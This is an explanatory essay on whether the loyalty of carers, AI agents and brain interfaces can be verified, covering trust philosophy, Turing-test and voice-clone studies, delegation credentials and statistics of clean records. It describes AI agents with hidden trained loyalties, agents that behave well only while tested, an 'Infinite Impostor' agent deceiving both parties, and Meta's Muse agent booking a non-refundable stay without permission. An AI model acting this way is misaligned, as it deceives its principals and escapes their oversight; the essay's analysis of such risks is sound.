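# Can the Loyalty of a Human or an AI Agent Be Verified?

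## What does it mean for an agent to be loyal?

People and organisations do much of their business through others. A patient sends a carer to the pharmacy, a company negotiates through its staff, and a growing number of people now give such errands to software. Lawyers and economists call the party that acts the "agent" and the party it acts for the "principal". An agent can be a human or a machine. An AI agent is a machine, usually a program built around a language model that can send messages, place orders and pay for things without a person approving each step.

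An agent is of little use without some freedom to act, but it can use that freedom to serve someone other than its principal. Principals hope loyalty will prevent this. For the purpose of verification, loyalty can be defined as a stable disposition to act for one's principal's interests when another course is open and tempting. It is difficult for an outsider to establish whether an agent has this disposition, because the agent may be an impostor, may secretly serve someone else, or may be faithful while a third party manipulates it.

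Most independent philosophical work on loyalty has appeared since 1980, according to John Kleinig in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* (revised 2026). In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier complained that moral philosophy had kept a "strange silence" about the related subject of trust.

### One order, four explanations

Suppose a pharmacy receives three orders on the same morning, each for twice a patient's usual dose of a strong painkiller. Her carer phones one in, and the AI agent that manages her prescriptions sends another. The third comes from her brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that turns brain signals into commands. Some of these devices also stimulate the brain. Her doctor may have doubled the dose, so there may be nothing wrong. If something is wrong, it could have happened in four ways.

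| | Human carer | AI agent | Brain interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor | A stranger gives the carer's name on the telephone | Another program uses the agent's stolen login | Someone sends commands from elsewhere under her device's identity |
| Knowing traitor | The carer means to sell the surplus tablets | Someone trained the agent to pad orders for a drug seller and to hide it | The maker wrote the decoder to round doses up, for a commission |
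| Faithful but deceived | The carer believed a forged letter from the doctor | The agent acted on the same forgery in her inbox | Someone altered the signals on their way to the decoder |
| Faithful but mistaken | The carer misread the label | The agent added an old prescription to a new one | The decoder took a stray signal for a "yes" |

All twelve stories end with the same pharmacy order. The order is evidence for one story over another only to the extent that it is more likely under that story. A doubled dose of an opioid might slightly raise a pharmacist's suspicion of theft, but it cannot distinguish a carer who plans to sell the tablets from one who believed a forged letter. Asking the carer does not help much either, because both will say that the doctor doubled the dose, the first lying and the second sincerely mistaken.

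The pharmacist can ring the doctor. That call would catch the bad order in all four cases and protect the patient, but it would reveal almost nothing about the agent. Checking the agent still matters, because the agent will be back next month and the right response depends on why the order was bad: new passwords for an impostor, dismissal for a traitor, a warning about forgeries for a carer who fell for one, and better labels for a carer who misread.

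The word "knowing" fits the human carer best. A decoder knows nothing, and if it pads orders, its maker is the one who knows. For AI models, researchers speak of a secret loyalty, a disposition to advance one party's interests that is hidden from those who deploy, audit or use the model. This term can be used without claiming anything about what the model knows. In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) calls today's online services double agents, because people use them as their own agents while the services also work for their corporate owners. He expects AI systems to fail their users both through the companies that control them and through outsiders who hack them. An agent that outsiders have hacked, or that a forged letter has misled, is a manipulated agent, meaning that a third party has altered its beliefs, inputs or aims without the principal's consent, whether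 or not the agent knows it.

### Loyalty, obedience and competence

Kleinig defines loyalty as a practical disposition to persist in an attachment that one values for its own sake. On his definition, persisting may require sacrifice, and it commits one to securing the other party's interests, or at least not jeopardising them. A disposition can exist without ever showing itself, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. If nobody has ever offered to buy a patient's tablets from a carer, the carer's clean record doesn't show whether they would refuse to sell them.

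The legal scholar George Fletcher, whom Kleinig discusses, proposed a conditional test of loyalty: "if [a] competitor appears and beckons, the loyal will refuse to follow". Kleinig finds this too narrow. Someone who gets up at two in the morning to fetch a stranded friend puts loyalty before comfort, even though there is no rival to refuse. The definition's phrase "when another course is open and tempting" is meant to cover both kinds of temptation. The definition also omits Kleinig's requirement that the agent value the attachment for its own sake. This makes it usable for machines, but it leaves out a real disagreement about whether machines qualify as loyal.

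Obedience is different from loyalty. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) contains a written "constitution" for a subordinate agent, modelled on Aristotle's account of the natural slave. Such an agent sets no goals of its own and accepts the user's guidance as the proper source of practical judgement. The trouble with pure obedience is that the agent obeys whoever holds the role of user. If an impostor takes over the patient's account, the agent will serve him as diligently as it served her.

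Loyal agents sometimes disobey. Kleinig points to the loyal opposition, and to whistle-blowers who occasionally claim to act out of loyalty to the organisation they expose. A carer who refuses to fetch the double dose that a patient demands on a bad night may well be more loyal than one who complies. But an agent's discretion has limits. In Baier's example, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. Even if his good will is perfect, he has acted in an untrustworthy way, because nobody entrusted him with redecorating the nursery.

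As for competence, Rowland Stout's *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* (2022) distinguishes being let down from being betrayed. A climbing partner who drops the rope lets the climber down. An author who misses a journal's deadline lets the editor down, but if he finishes the promised paper and sends it to a rival journal, the editor may feel betrayed, because their joint work depended on a preferential commitment. The carer who makes a mistake in the pharmacy example lets someone down, as the climbing partner does.

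Tests of AI agents make a similar distinction in their scoring. In one experiment, *Loyal Agents* (2026) prompts language models to act as a loyal agent, work out the user's real objective and decide which private facts to withhold, then scores usefulness and leakage separately. Two of the models had similar usefulness scores (64.3 and 63.9) but leakage scores of 32.8 and 21.3, where lower is better. The judge was another language model, and a leak can result from clumsiness, so the gap should not be read as a measured difference in loyalty. It does suggest that usefulness is a poor guide to how an agent handles its principal's private information.

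### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude that one party has towards another, while trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make the other party worth relying on. Carolyn McLeod's *Trust* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) gives competence and willingness as the clear conditions of trustworthiness, and loyalty belongs under willingness. A person can also trust someone in action while distrusting them in thought. Stout's climber may grab a hand that he does not expect to hold, because there is nothing else to grab. A pharmacist who fills a doubtful order because the patient is in pain is in much the same position.

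Baier's main contribution was to distinguish trust from reliance. Trust, for Baier, is reliance on another's good will. After someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop, people may have to keep buying there even though they no longer trust anybody. They can still rely on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. Similarly, Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have had reason to be disappointed but not to feel let down.

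Much of what people call trust in software looks like reliance in this sense. Schneier calls it social trust, the confidence in strangers and services that laws and security technology make possible. He thinks that people regularly confuse it with the trust they place in friends, and that companies profit from the confusion.

McLeod notes that past some threshold, the more a person monitors and constrains another, the less she trusts him, and that a guarantee of good behaviour would leave no need for trust. A perfect check of loyalty would therefore replace trust with reliance. A pharmacy would surely accept that, but a patient choosing someone to live in her house might not.

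### The proposal for "AI loyalty"

*AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to AI assistants. It defines AI systems as loyal to the degree that their design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones transparent, and puts users' interests first. Some of its criteria bear directly on verification. Designers should remove clear conflicts, such as recommendations that earn the maker money, and tell users plainly about any that remain. The system's goals should be open enough for users or auditors to compare them with the users' own. Ideally, the system would learn its values from the user's revealed preferences, meaning what can be inferred from her choices about what she wants.

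The paper expects such loyalty to be stronger than a doctor's or lawyer's because an AI presumably has no salary or pride of its own to protect. This inference looks weak, since an agent with no interests of its own can still serve someone else's, and the paper itself describes assistants that steer purchases towards particular vendors. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) places the duty of loyalty on the developers who control the assistant, which seems more appropriate.

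The computer scientist Stuart Russell had raised a different objection, that an assistant could stay within the law and still harm other people to serve its user. In his example, a user has accidentally booked two dinners for the same evening, one with his wife for their twentieth anniversary and one with a secretary-general who is flying in. The assistant solves the problem by having the secretary-general's plane delayed. According to Aguirre and colleagues, Russell's remedy is to have the AI follow consequentialism, the moral theory that judges acts by their results.

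Aguirre and colleagues answer that a truly loyal assistant would reflect its user's own values and manners, and few hosts would want a guest's plane delayed for their convenience. In their proposal, simple assistants would have consideration for others built in. More advanced ones could let users set how much weight other people's interests get, above a required minimum. Very sophisticated ones could learn the weights from their users' decisions, within hard ethical limits. They concede that this does nothing about users who are bad actors.

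The reply works when the user is considerate. When the user is inconsiderate, third parties are protected only by the minimum weight and the hard limits, which are restrictions on loyalty. So a narrower form of Russell's objection survives: an agent's loyalty to its principal does not make it safe for third parties such as the pharmacy. If the patient has become dependent on her painkiller and wants more than her doctor allows, a thoroughly loyal agent might lie to the pharmacist for her. Even a pharmacist who had somehow proved the agent's loyalty to the patient would still need to ring the doctor.

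The same case shows that "interests" can be hard to define, because the patient's wish tonight conflicts with her health next year. Aguirre and colleagues admit that there is no settled way to measure a user's best interest or to choose between conflicting interests. They suggest treating plain disloyalty, such as making a worse decision in return for a kickback, as a separate and easier problem. These questions were still largely unsettled at a later workshop that Consumer Reports describes in *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents*. Participants debated whether a loyal agent must only avoid harming the consumer or must actively advance the consumer's interests, and they left open how to measure or certify loyalty.

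### Can someone install loyalty?

Any loyalty an AI agent has comes from its developers' training. Some philosophers would doubt that loyalty produced this way is really loyalty. The same doubt applies to humans, since families, armies and sects also try to make their members loyal.

In Fletcher's example, a guard dog that leaves its post for a burglar's steak does not betray its owner; it was inadequately trained. If only a creature capable of betrayal can be loyal, then an AI agent that acts against its user's interests has malfunctioned rather than committed treachery. Schneier similarly holds that AI systems have no agency and that some human is always responsible for what they do. The philosopher Simon Keller thinks that people's unchosen loyalties, especially patriotism, tend towards bad faith because people resist examining them and explain away whatever counts against them.

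But excluding installed loyalty would rule out most familiar cases. Attachments to family, tribe and country usually form before people can choose them, and Kleinig mentions that R. T. Allen takes this lack of choice to be what distinguishes loyalty from other commitments. Kleinig also considers the theory that loyalty began as an evolved survival mechanism, and replies that this origin would not discredit what loyalty has since become for creatures who can reflect. He grants Keller that unchosen loyalties may be harder to question. But a citizen can question her patriotism when her country behaves badly, much as she can question a friendship when the friend does.

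The sceptics' better arguments depend more on what the agent can do now than on how it became loyal. Keller's patriot will not examine his loyalty, and Fletcher's dog cannot be disloyal. These objections apply to indoctrination that destroys a person's ability to examine a loyalty and to betray it, but not to an upbringing that leaves that ability intact. It is hard to say which of these a language model's training resembles. The model can write out reasons for abandoning its principal, but it is much less clear that those reasons could lead it to do so, as they might lead a person.

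A verifier doesn't need to settle all of this dispute. The dog that takes the steak and the watchman who takes a bribe both leave the door unguarded, and the thin definition of loyalty as a stable disposition covers what the householder needs to know. But the dispute matters in practice in two ways. Whoever could install one disposition in an agent could perhaps hide another behind it, so the agent's training history is itself evidence. The distinction between disloyalty and incompetence is also less clear for AI agents, since faulty training might explain either.

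### Motive or conduct

Philosophers of trust also disagree about whether motives count at all. Baier considers good will essential. According to McLeod, Katherine Hawley holds that a trustworthy person need only do what she has committed herself to do, whatever her motive. Russell Hardin takes a position in between, that trustworthy people look after your interests because they want the relationship to continue. McLeod answers Hardin with the case of an employer who treats the women on his staff well so that they will stay and he can keep daydreaming about them. He is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why. On loyalty in particular, Kleinig leans towards judging people by their conduct, and considers perseverance despite personal disadvantage a better test than strength of feeling.

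If loyalty is a matter of conduct, a verifier can work from records, but the carer's record covers only situations that have come up, while a disposition extends to those that have not. If loyalty is a matter of motive, even a complete record is not enough. The carer could run errands honestly for ten years out of either affection for the patient or fear of the family's weekly tablet count, and the verifier would need some way of looking inside the agent to tell which.

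Motives matter even to someone who cares only about conduct, because they help to predict it. The carer who fears the count will probably behave differently when the family stops counting, while the affectionate one probably won't. It is unclear whether an AI agent has motives in this sense. For a verifier, the counterpart is whatever in the trained model determines its behaviour in untested circumstances.

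## Who or what is acting, and on whose authority?

A verifier has to know which agent she is dealing with before she can ask what drives it. A pharmacist who receives a telephone order for a double dose may want to know whether the caller is a person or a program, whether it is the patient's usual carer or usual AI agent, and whether the patient authorised the order. Listening closely used to help a lot with the first two questions. It now helps much less, and most current work on identity tries to replace listening with cryptography.

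### Telling people from machines

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to pick out the human. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports that interrogators picked one language model as the human more often than they picked the real people. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a longer replication.

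The two researchers recruited 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 paid participants from the recruitment site Prolific. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a human and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then judged which one was human, so random guessing would be right half the time. Some models received only a basic prompt, with some background and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators chose the AI over the human.

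| AI witness | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | |
| GPT-5 with persona | | | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Jones and Bergen explain that a machine can score above 50% because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of what people are like, and a machine can match that idea better than a randomly chosen person does. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well if someone had told them to play a slangy nineteen-year-old too. The persona clearly mattered a lot, because GPT-4o without one did about as badly as ELIZA. But the need for a persona does little to protect a pharmacist, since anyone using a model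 to impersonate a carer will write it one.

Extra time didn't enable interrogators to reliably identify the human in the replication, where 205 people played 396 games of fifteen minutes each. Familiarity with chatbots didn't consistently help either. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or used a stock trick, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few people tried these methods, and it is unclear whether the methods worked or skilful interrogators happened to use them. A pharmacist could try them on a caller, but they would puzzle some carers.

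Interrogators in these games also had the advantage of knowing that exactly one of their two witnesses was human, while a pharmacist has a single caller and nothing to compare it with. *Who are you?* (2026) cites an experiment closer to her situation, in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with one partner, either a human or a language model. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% of games against a bot. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model also passed a more recent test in Finnish, though only 36 people completed the experiment.

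Software can do better than people at telling humans from chatbots. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automated judges 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical regularities in wording, found the human in 89% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, did so in 78%, and the original human interrogators in 55%. Claude was right 96% of the time when the chatbot had no persona but only 59% when it had one. GPTZero stayed accurate when chatbots had personas, but its accuracy fell to 59% on the rule-based chatbot ELIZA, which Claude identified every time. Hager and colleagues therefore suggest that GPTZero detects language models rather than machines in general.

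These tools may perform worse at the pharmacy than they did in testing. GPTZero's accuracy was 77% when it judged conversations singly instead of in pairs. The chatbots were also older than the best-performing judges, whose training may have included some of the chatbots' output. A detector with this record would be a reasonable basis for taking a second look at an order, but not for refusing it.

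### Voices and faces

Machines were easier to detect in live speech, at least in 2025. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 397 people to listen to short recorded conversations, some between people and some involving nine systems that hear speech and answer aloud. Across 2,968 judgments, listeners took the systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time, and real speakers for human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems followed the conversation well, but their even rhythm and lack of hesitations and breaths revealed them as machines. These are engineering problems, and the researchers collected the data by September 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since.

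An impostor doesn't need a machine that can converse, because he can type what he wants to say and have software speak it in a cloned voice. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played single clips to 300 listeners, who correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested 172 young adults, who were 54% accurate on voices and 65% accurate on faces. Participants' confidence did not predict whether they were right about a voice, and people who were good at judging faces were not reliably good at judging voices.

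How well people detect fakes varies with the material. For video, *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports that viewers caught 72% of fakes and accepted 79% of real clips, with equal confidence in both. For still images, *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine earlier studies of synthetic faces, many of which found that untrained people performed close to chance. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025), Gray, Davis and colleagues found that people with exceptional face-recognition skills spotted 41% of synthetic faces. Ordinary participants spotted about 30%, fewer than they would have by random guessing.

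Training has had mixed results. Both groups in that experiment improved after about five minutes of instruction on flaws such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), feedback and a second attempt raised accuracy on one set of videos from 63% to 68%, but participants still overrated themselves by about twelve points. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech but did not make them better at detecting it.

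Suspicion also leads people to mistake real voices for fakes. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a study of 1,768 people, listeners did worse on real recordings than on most kinds of fake because they had started to doubt genuine voices. If ten of a pharmacy's next thousand callers use cloned voices, and the pharmacist performs as Barrington's listeners did, she will flag about six of the ten clones and about 323 of the 990 genuine callers. In practice, she would probably become less suspicious after a few embarrassing calls and then miss more of the clones.

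### Which person, and which program?

Voice clones fool listeners even more often when the task is to recognise a particular speaker than when it is to detect a machine. Barrington and colleagues asked another 304 listeners whether two clips came from the same person, without mentioning AI. When one clip was a real speaker and the other a clone of that speaker, the typical listener answered "same" 83% of the time. For two different people with similar voices, the figure was 11%. So listeners could usually tell similar speakers apart, but they usually mistook a clone for the person it copied.

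None of these listeners knew the speakers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that a partner or close friend may be much harder to fool, since people have detailed memories of the voices they know best. A pharmacist who speaks to the carer for a minute each month probably doesn't know her voice well enough for this to help much. Familiarity may give less protection with photographs, if *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* is right.

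*The End of Trust* (Zafar, Nemecek and Ayday, 2026) describes an attack called the Infinite Impostor, in which an AI agent places itself between two people who already trust each other, such as a carer and a pharmacist. It poses as each to the other, passing on most messages faithfully while it collects information. Convincing deception used to require hours of skilled work for each victim, and Zafar and colleagues argue that AI agents remove that limit. They conclude that security should assume any interaction may be synthetic and evaluate actions instead of authenticating actors.

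This conclusion goes too far. The evidence for it mostly concerns cues such as faces, voices, manners and reputations, which software can imitate. A cryptographic key doesn't rely on such cues. The carer's phone generates two mathematically linked numbers, keeps one secret as the private key and gives the other, the public key, to the pharmacy. The phone can then sign an order with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Imitating her voice perfectly doesn't help anyone produce that signature. If the carer handed over her public key in person, an agent between her and the pharmacy could delay her signed orders, but if it changed a dose, the signature would no longer match.

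With keys in use, the impostor has to steal a private key or register his own key under the carer's name. If he steals the carer's key, the pharmacy can't tell that someone else is using it. In Biometric Update's *Indicio*, Trevor Butterworth of Indicio, a company that sells identity software, compares an agent's login to a hotel room key. The hotel can tell that the key opened the door, but it assumes that the guest was holding it.

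For programs, it is also unclear what "which one" means. Flanagan (2026) raises this problem in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after the November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. She notes that engineers have often failed to distinguish the identity of a piece of software from that of one running copy. Thousands of patients might use the same prescription agent, so the pharmacist can learn almost nothing from the product's name about whose copy is calling. That copy may also start a subagent to handle part of the errand. Attestation, signed evidence from a device about which software it is running, can help identify the product, but the pharmacist would still need to know whose agent it is.

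### The North Korean remote workers

North Korean computer workers have obtained jobs at American companies through false registration. The worker applies for a remote position under an American's stolen identity. The employer mails a laptop to an address in the United States, where an accomplice keeps it running alongside dozens of others, and the worker logs in from abroad. In July 2025 a court sentenced Christina Chapman, who ran one of these "laptop farms" from her home in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. According to the US Department of Justice, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 American businesses and brought in over $17 million for Chapman and the North Korean government.

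KnowBe4, a company that trains other firms' staff to recognise deception, hired one of these workers. The company reported in July 2024 that he had got through four video interviews. His photograph was a stock picture altered with AI, and he passed the background check because he was using a real American's identity. KnowBe4 discovered the problem when the laptop it had sent him began loading malware.

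AI has since taken over more of the work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in August 2025 that North Korean operators had used Claude to invent professional histories, pass coding tests and do the job once hired. Some apparently could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude.

Both a human and an AI did the employee's work. A man sat at the keyboard and decided what to send, a model wrote much of it, and the name on the payroll belonged to someone who knew nothing about the job. Knowing this would not have helped the employer much. A perfect test for a human at the keyboard would have correctly passed the man, but it would not have shown that he served a government that, according to US officials, takes much of these workers' pay.

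His output was poor evidence too, because many of these workers did the job competently so that they could keep it and earn the money. A stricter check at hiring, such as meeting the applicant in person with his passport, would probably have kept this man out, but it would have let in an American with a genuine passport who had agreed to pass the company's files to someone else.

Zafar and colleagues describe the same trick with the roles reversed. A fake recruiter invites a target to an "AI-based video interview", now an ordinary part of looking for work, and records several minutes of clear video and speech. The recording is enough to impersonate the applicant at a real interview elsewhere.

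### Personhood credentials

Some websites only need proof that an account belongs to a real person who doesn't have many other accounts. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to provide that proof without revealing who the person is.

An issuer, perhaps a government office, first checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials, for instance by examining her passport or scanning her iris. Her phone then generates a key pair, and in one version of the design the issuer adds her public key to a published list of valid keys.

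Later, a website requires her to prove that she is a person. Her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows the phone holds the private key for some entry on the list without revealing which entry. The proof reveals only that she is one of perhaps forty million people.

To limit each person to one account, the phone also combines the private key *k* with the website's name *s* to compute a pseudonym, *p = F(k, s)*. *F* always gives the same output for the same inputs, so if she tries to open a second account, the website receives the same pseudonym and can refuse. A different website has a different *s*, so her pseudonym there looks unrelated to the first, and the two sites can't match their records even with the issuer's help. The limit applies to each issuer separately, though, so someone who enrols with five issuers can have five accounts on any website that accepts all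 five.

The obvious weakness is that the holder can lend or sell the credential. She can hand over her phone or let an AI agent use it, and the website will receive the same proof it would have received from her. Issuers can make this harder by making credentials expire and requiring a new face or fingerprint scan, though this somewhat reduces convenience and privacy. Issuers still can't stop her from scanning her face and then typing whatever a buyer tells her to.

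Lending personhood credentials does less damage when they are meant to limit the number of accounts. Someone who wants a hundred thousand fake accounts has to find and pay a hundred thousand people, which is expensive and hard to keep secret. But the pharmacist is worried about a single bad order, which takes only one borrowed credential. Personhood credentials therefore seem promising against large numbers of bots but nearly useless against an individual traitor, who is usually a person already. A pharmacy that required one would also turn away the patient's legitimate AI agent, which shouldn't have to pretend to be a person.

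### Delegation credentials

The simplest way to let an AI agent act for someone is to give it that person's password. Michael Zureik, an adviser to Indicio, gives an example of the problem this can cause. A traveller called Sarah gives her household AI assistant her frequent-flyer login so that it can watch fares, and one night it redeems 120,000 miles. Her husband may have asked about a flight, or a thief may have taken over the account, but the airline can tell only that someone redeemed the miles.

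Airlines have responded in opposite ways. United announced in November 2026 that it would block unauthorised agents, which shuts out Sarah as well as the thief. Delta accepts agents that log in through a customer's account and holds the customer responsible for them, but this doesn't establish who gave the order.

A delegation credential is a signed record stating who authorised an agent, to do what, and for how long. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) sets out a design based on OAuth, the protocol that already lets people give one app limited access to their account with another. Vendors' versions differ in detail, but at the pharmacy the process would go roughly like this:

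1. A government or bank checks the patient's identity and signs a digital credential that ties her name to her public key.
2. Her AI agent gets a key pair of its own, so it never needs her password.
3. She signs a delegation to the agent's public key. It might allow the agent to reorder one named painkiller at the prescribed dose, once a month, until the end of March.
4. The agent signs each order with its own private key and sends the order with the delegation and her credential attached.
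5. The pharmacy starts with an issuer it already trusts and follows the signatures from the issuer to the patient, from the patient to the agent, and from the agent to the order. It then compares the order with the limits and dates, and checks that nobody has cancelled anything in the chain.

According to Biometric Update, the World Bank recommends in a report with the UN's telecommunications agency that each delegation name the principal, the grantor and the agent. It should also state the permitted acts and their limits, how long it is valid, its current status, and whether the agent may delegate further. The principal and the grantor can be different people. A daughter with legal authority over her mother's affairs might sign for her, and the pharmacy would then need proof of that authority as well.

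If the agent passes part of the errand to a subagent, the chain gains a link. In a sound design, the subagent may do only what every link permits, and its authority ends when the first link expires. A patient who allows one painkiller once a month can then be sure that no subagent has permission to order two, however long the chain grows.

Revoking a credential is harder than signing one. If the patient loses her phone, she or the issuer can mark the credential as cancelled, but this protects her only if the pharmacy checks before filling the order. A central register makes checking easy, but it also lets its operator see everywhere she shops, and her agent stops working if the register breaks down. Short expiry times are a good partial substitute for revocation because a delegation that lasts ten minutes hardly needs revoking, although a person or system then has to keep issuing new ones.

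### Where the standards stand

There is no settled standard for any of this yet. The US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the standards agency NIST, published a concept paper in February 2026 and asked for comments. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, told an industry conference that the centre received about 650 emails, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. The centre has published a summary of them. Galluzzo acknowledged that standards are normally much more mature when the centre starts this kind of work.

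More respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to start again. Many of the tools they suggested, such as SPIFFE and WIMSE, come from work on how programs in large computer systems identify themselves to one another. NIST's first task is to set baseline requirements for identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing who delegated what. It plans to cover consumers as well as companies. It also wants agents to have as little access as possible for as short a time as possible, but Galluzzo warned of consent exhaustion, where people get so many approval requests that they stop reading them.

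The topic came up at the IETF's November meeting in the OAuth and WIMSE working groups, and in an exploratory session on tracing delegation among agents. Flanagan's account suggests that the engineers have plenty of mechanisms but less agreement on when to use them. A service that knows which program is making a request still has very little basis for deciding whether to allow it. It can often check that an agent has authority without learning who granted it.

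Her main worry is privacy. An agent's instructions can reveal that its user needs a flight that suits a medical condition and gets the user to a job interview kept secret from an employer. The airline doesn't need to know any of this, but a detailed record of delegation could expose it to anyone able to link the agent's dealings together. More informative chains of authority therefore put privacy at risk, especially for patients buying opioids.

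### Where a valid chain stops

Suppose the AI agent's painkiller order arrives and passes every check. The pharmacist now knows that the delegation was signed with the patient's registered key and the order with the agent's. She also knows that the order was within the limits and that nobody had reported a problem. Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that the new identity layer for agents identifies who is making a request but leaves the recipient to decide whether to accept it.

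Even the patient's own signature may not show that she approved a request. A passkey is a private key that a phone or computer uses in place of a password. Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells face-recognition checks, points out that if an agent can use its owner's passkey, nobody can tell from the result whether the owner or the agent approved a request. His company has released a specification that calls for evidence an agent can't supply, such as a live scan of the owner's face. This would close a gap, though iProov has an obvious interest in saying so. Such evidence still wouldn't show whether the patient read what she was approving, or whether someone had deceived her or her agent beforehand.

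Limits in the delegation can block some disloyal acts. If the patient has capped the dose, the pharmacy will reject a double order, whatever the reason for it. But an agent trained to favour a drug seller could order the permitted dose as early as the rules allow, choose the most expensive brand, or always use the pharmacy that pays its maker a commission, and each of these orders would pass every check. A pharmacy can verify by computer that an order stays within the delegation's limits, but it has no comparable way to verify that the agent obeyed a clause requiring it to choose with the patient's interests in mind.

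The patient could tighten the limits, but an agent with no choices left would be little help to her. Meta's staff ran into the problem of scope while testing the company's Muse agent, which booked a non-refundable Airbnb without permission, according to internal messages that Reuters obtained and Biometric Update describes. A delegation that excluded bookings would have stopped the purchase, but one that allowed bookings and left out refund terms would have authorised it. The purchase would have been just as unwelcome, and few people think of every such term in advance.

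The North Korean workers also had valid authority in this sense. The companies that hired them issued them genuine logins and knowingly gave those accounts permission for everything the workers did with them. Better signatures on their work would have proved only that it came from the employees who were supposed to be doing it.

A chain of authority is probably most useful after something has gone wrong. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, because a record of who authorised what helps people decide who should pay. The prospect of liability may also keep some agents, or at least their makers, honest. This deterrent works best on a carer with a job to lose or a company with assets to seize, and much less well on someone in another country using another person's name.

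## Can good conduct prove loyalty?

A clean record is evidence of loyalty only to the extent that a disloyal agent would have done something wrong by now. Suppose a pharmacist knows that an order comes from the patient's usual carer or usual AI agent, and looks at how that agent has behaved so far. A disloyal agent that is waiting for a better opportunity behaves as well as a loyal one, so nobody can tell the two apart by their conduct until the opportunity comes.

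### What a clean record is worth

Statisticians measure the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio:

*LR = P(clean record | loyal) / P(clean record | disloyal)*

The top line is the probability of the record if the agent is loyal, and the bottom line is its probability if the agent is disloyal. The odds of loyalty after seeing the record equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The starting odds depend on the base rate, which is the share of disloyal agents in the group.

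Suppose a carer has collected a patient's tablets for 24 months and the family's count has been right every time. A loyal carer would almost certainly produce that record. A dishonest carer with a 10% chance of stealing each month would have a 0.9²⁴ chance of producing it, or about 8%, so the record is about 12.5 times as likely to come from a loyal carer as from her. But a dishonest carer who is waiting for the family to stop counting would also almost certainly produce it, so even a twenty-year record would not help the family distinguish her from a loyal one.

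The family doesn't know which kind of dishonest carer to worry about. If half of dishonest carers steal in one month out of ten and the other half wait, a dishonest carer has a 54% chance of a clean record and the ratio is about 1.9. More years barely help, because they can rule out only the carers who don't wait, so the ratio can never rise above 2. In general, the ceiling is one divided by the share of disloyal agents who would wait.

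A long clean record is still useful, because many dishonest people are greedy or careless, and the record is good evidence that someone isn't one of them. But its value depends heavily on a guess about how many traitors are patient, and this carer's record doesn't help with that guess.

### Three hundred clean orders

With an AI agent, an examiner can run hundreds of trial orders in an afternoon. Let *p* be the chance that the agent mishandles any one order, and assume that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

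*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

*n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3*

*p ≈ 3/n*

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*. After 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1%. An agent that mishandled more than 1% of orders would have had less than a 5% chance of handling all 300 correctly. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials. A tighter bound matters for widely used software, because a 1% failure rate across a million orders would mean 10,000 bad ones.

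The bound also assumes that the trials resemble the orders the agent will handle later. Suppose the agent pads orders only when the patient is in hospital and nobody at home is counting tablets. If every trial features a patient at home, the agent will pass them all, whether there are 300 or three million. The bound then applies only to patients at home, and the failure rate for patients in hospital could be as high as 100%.

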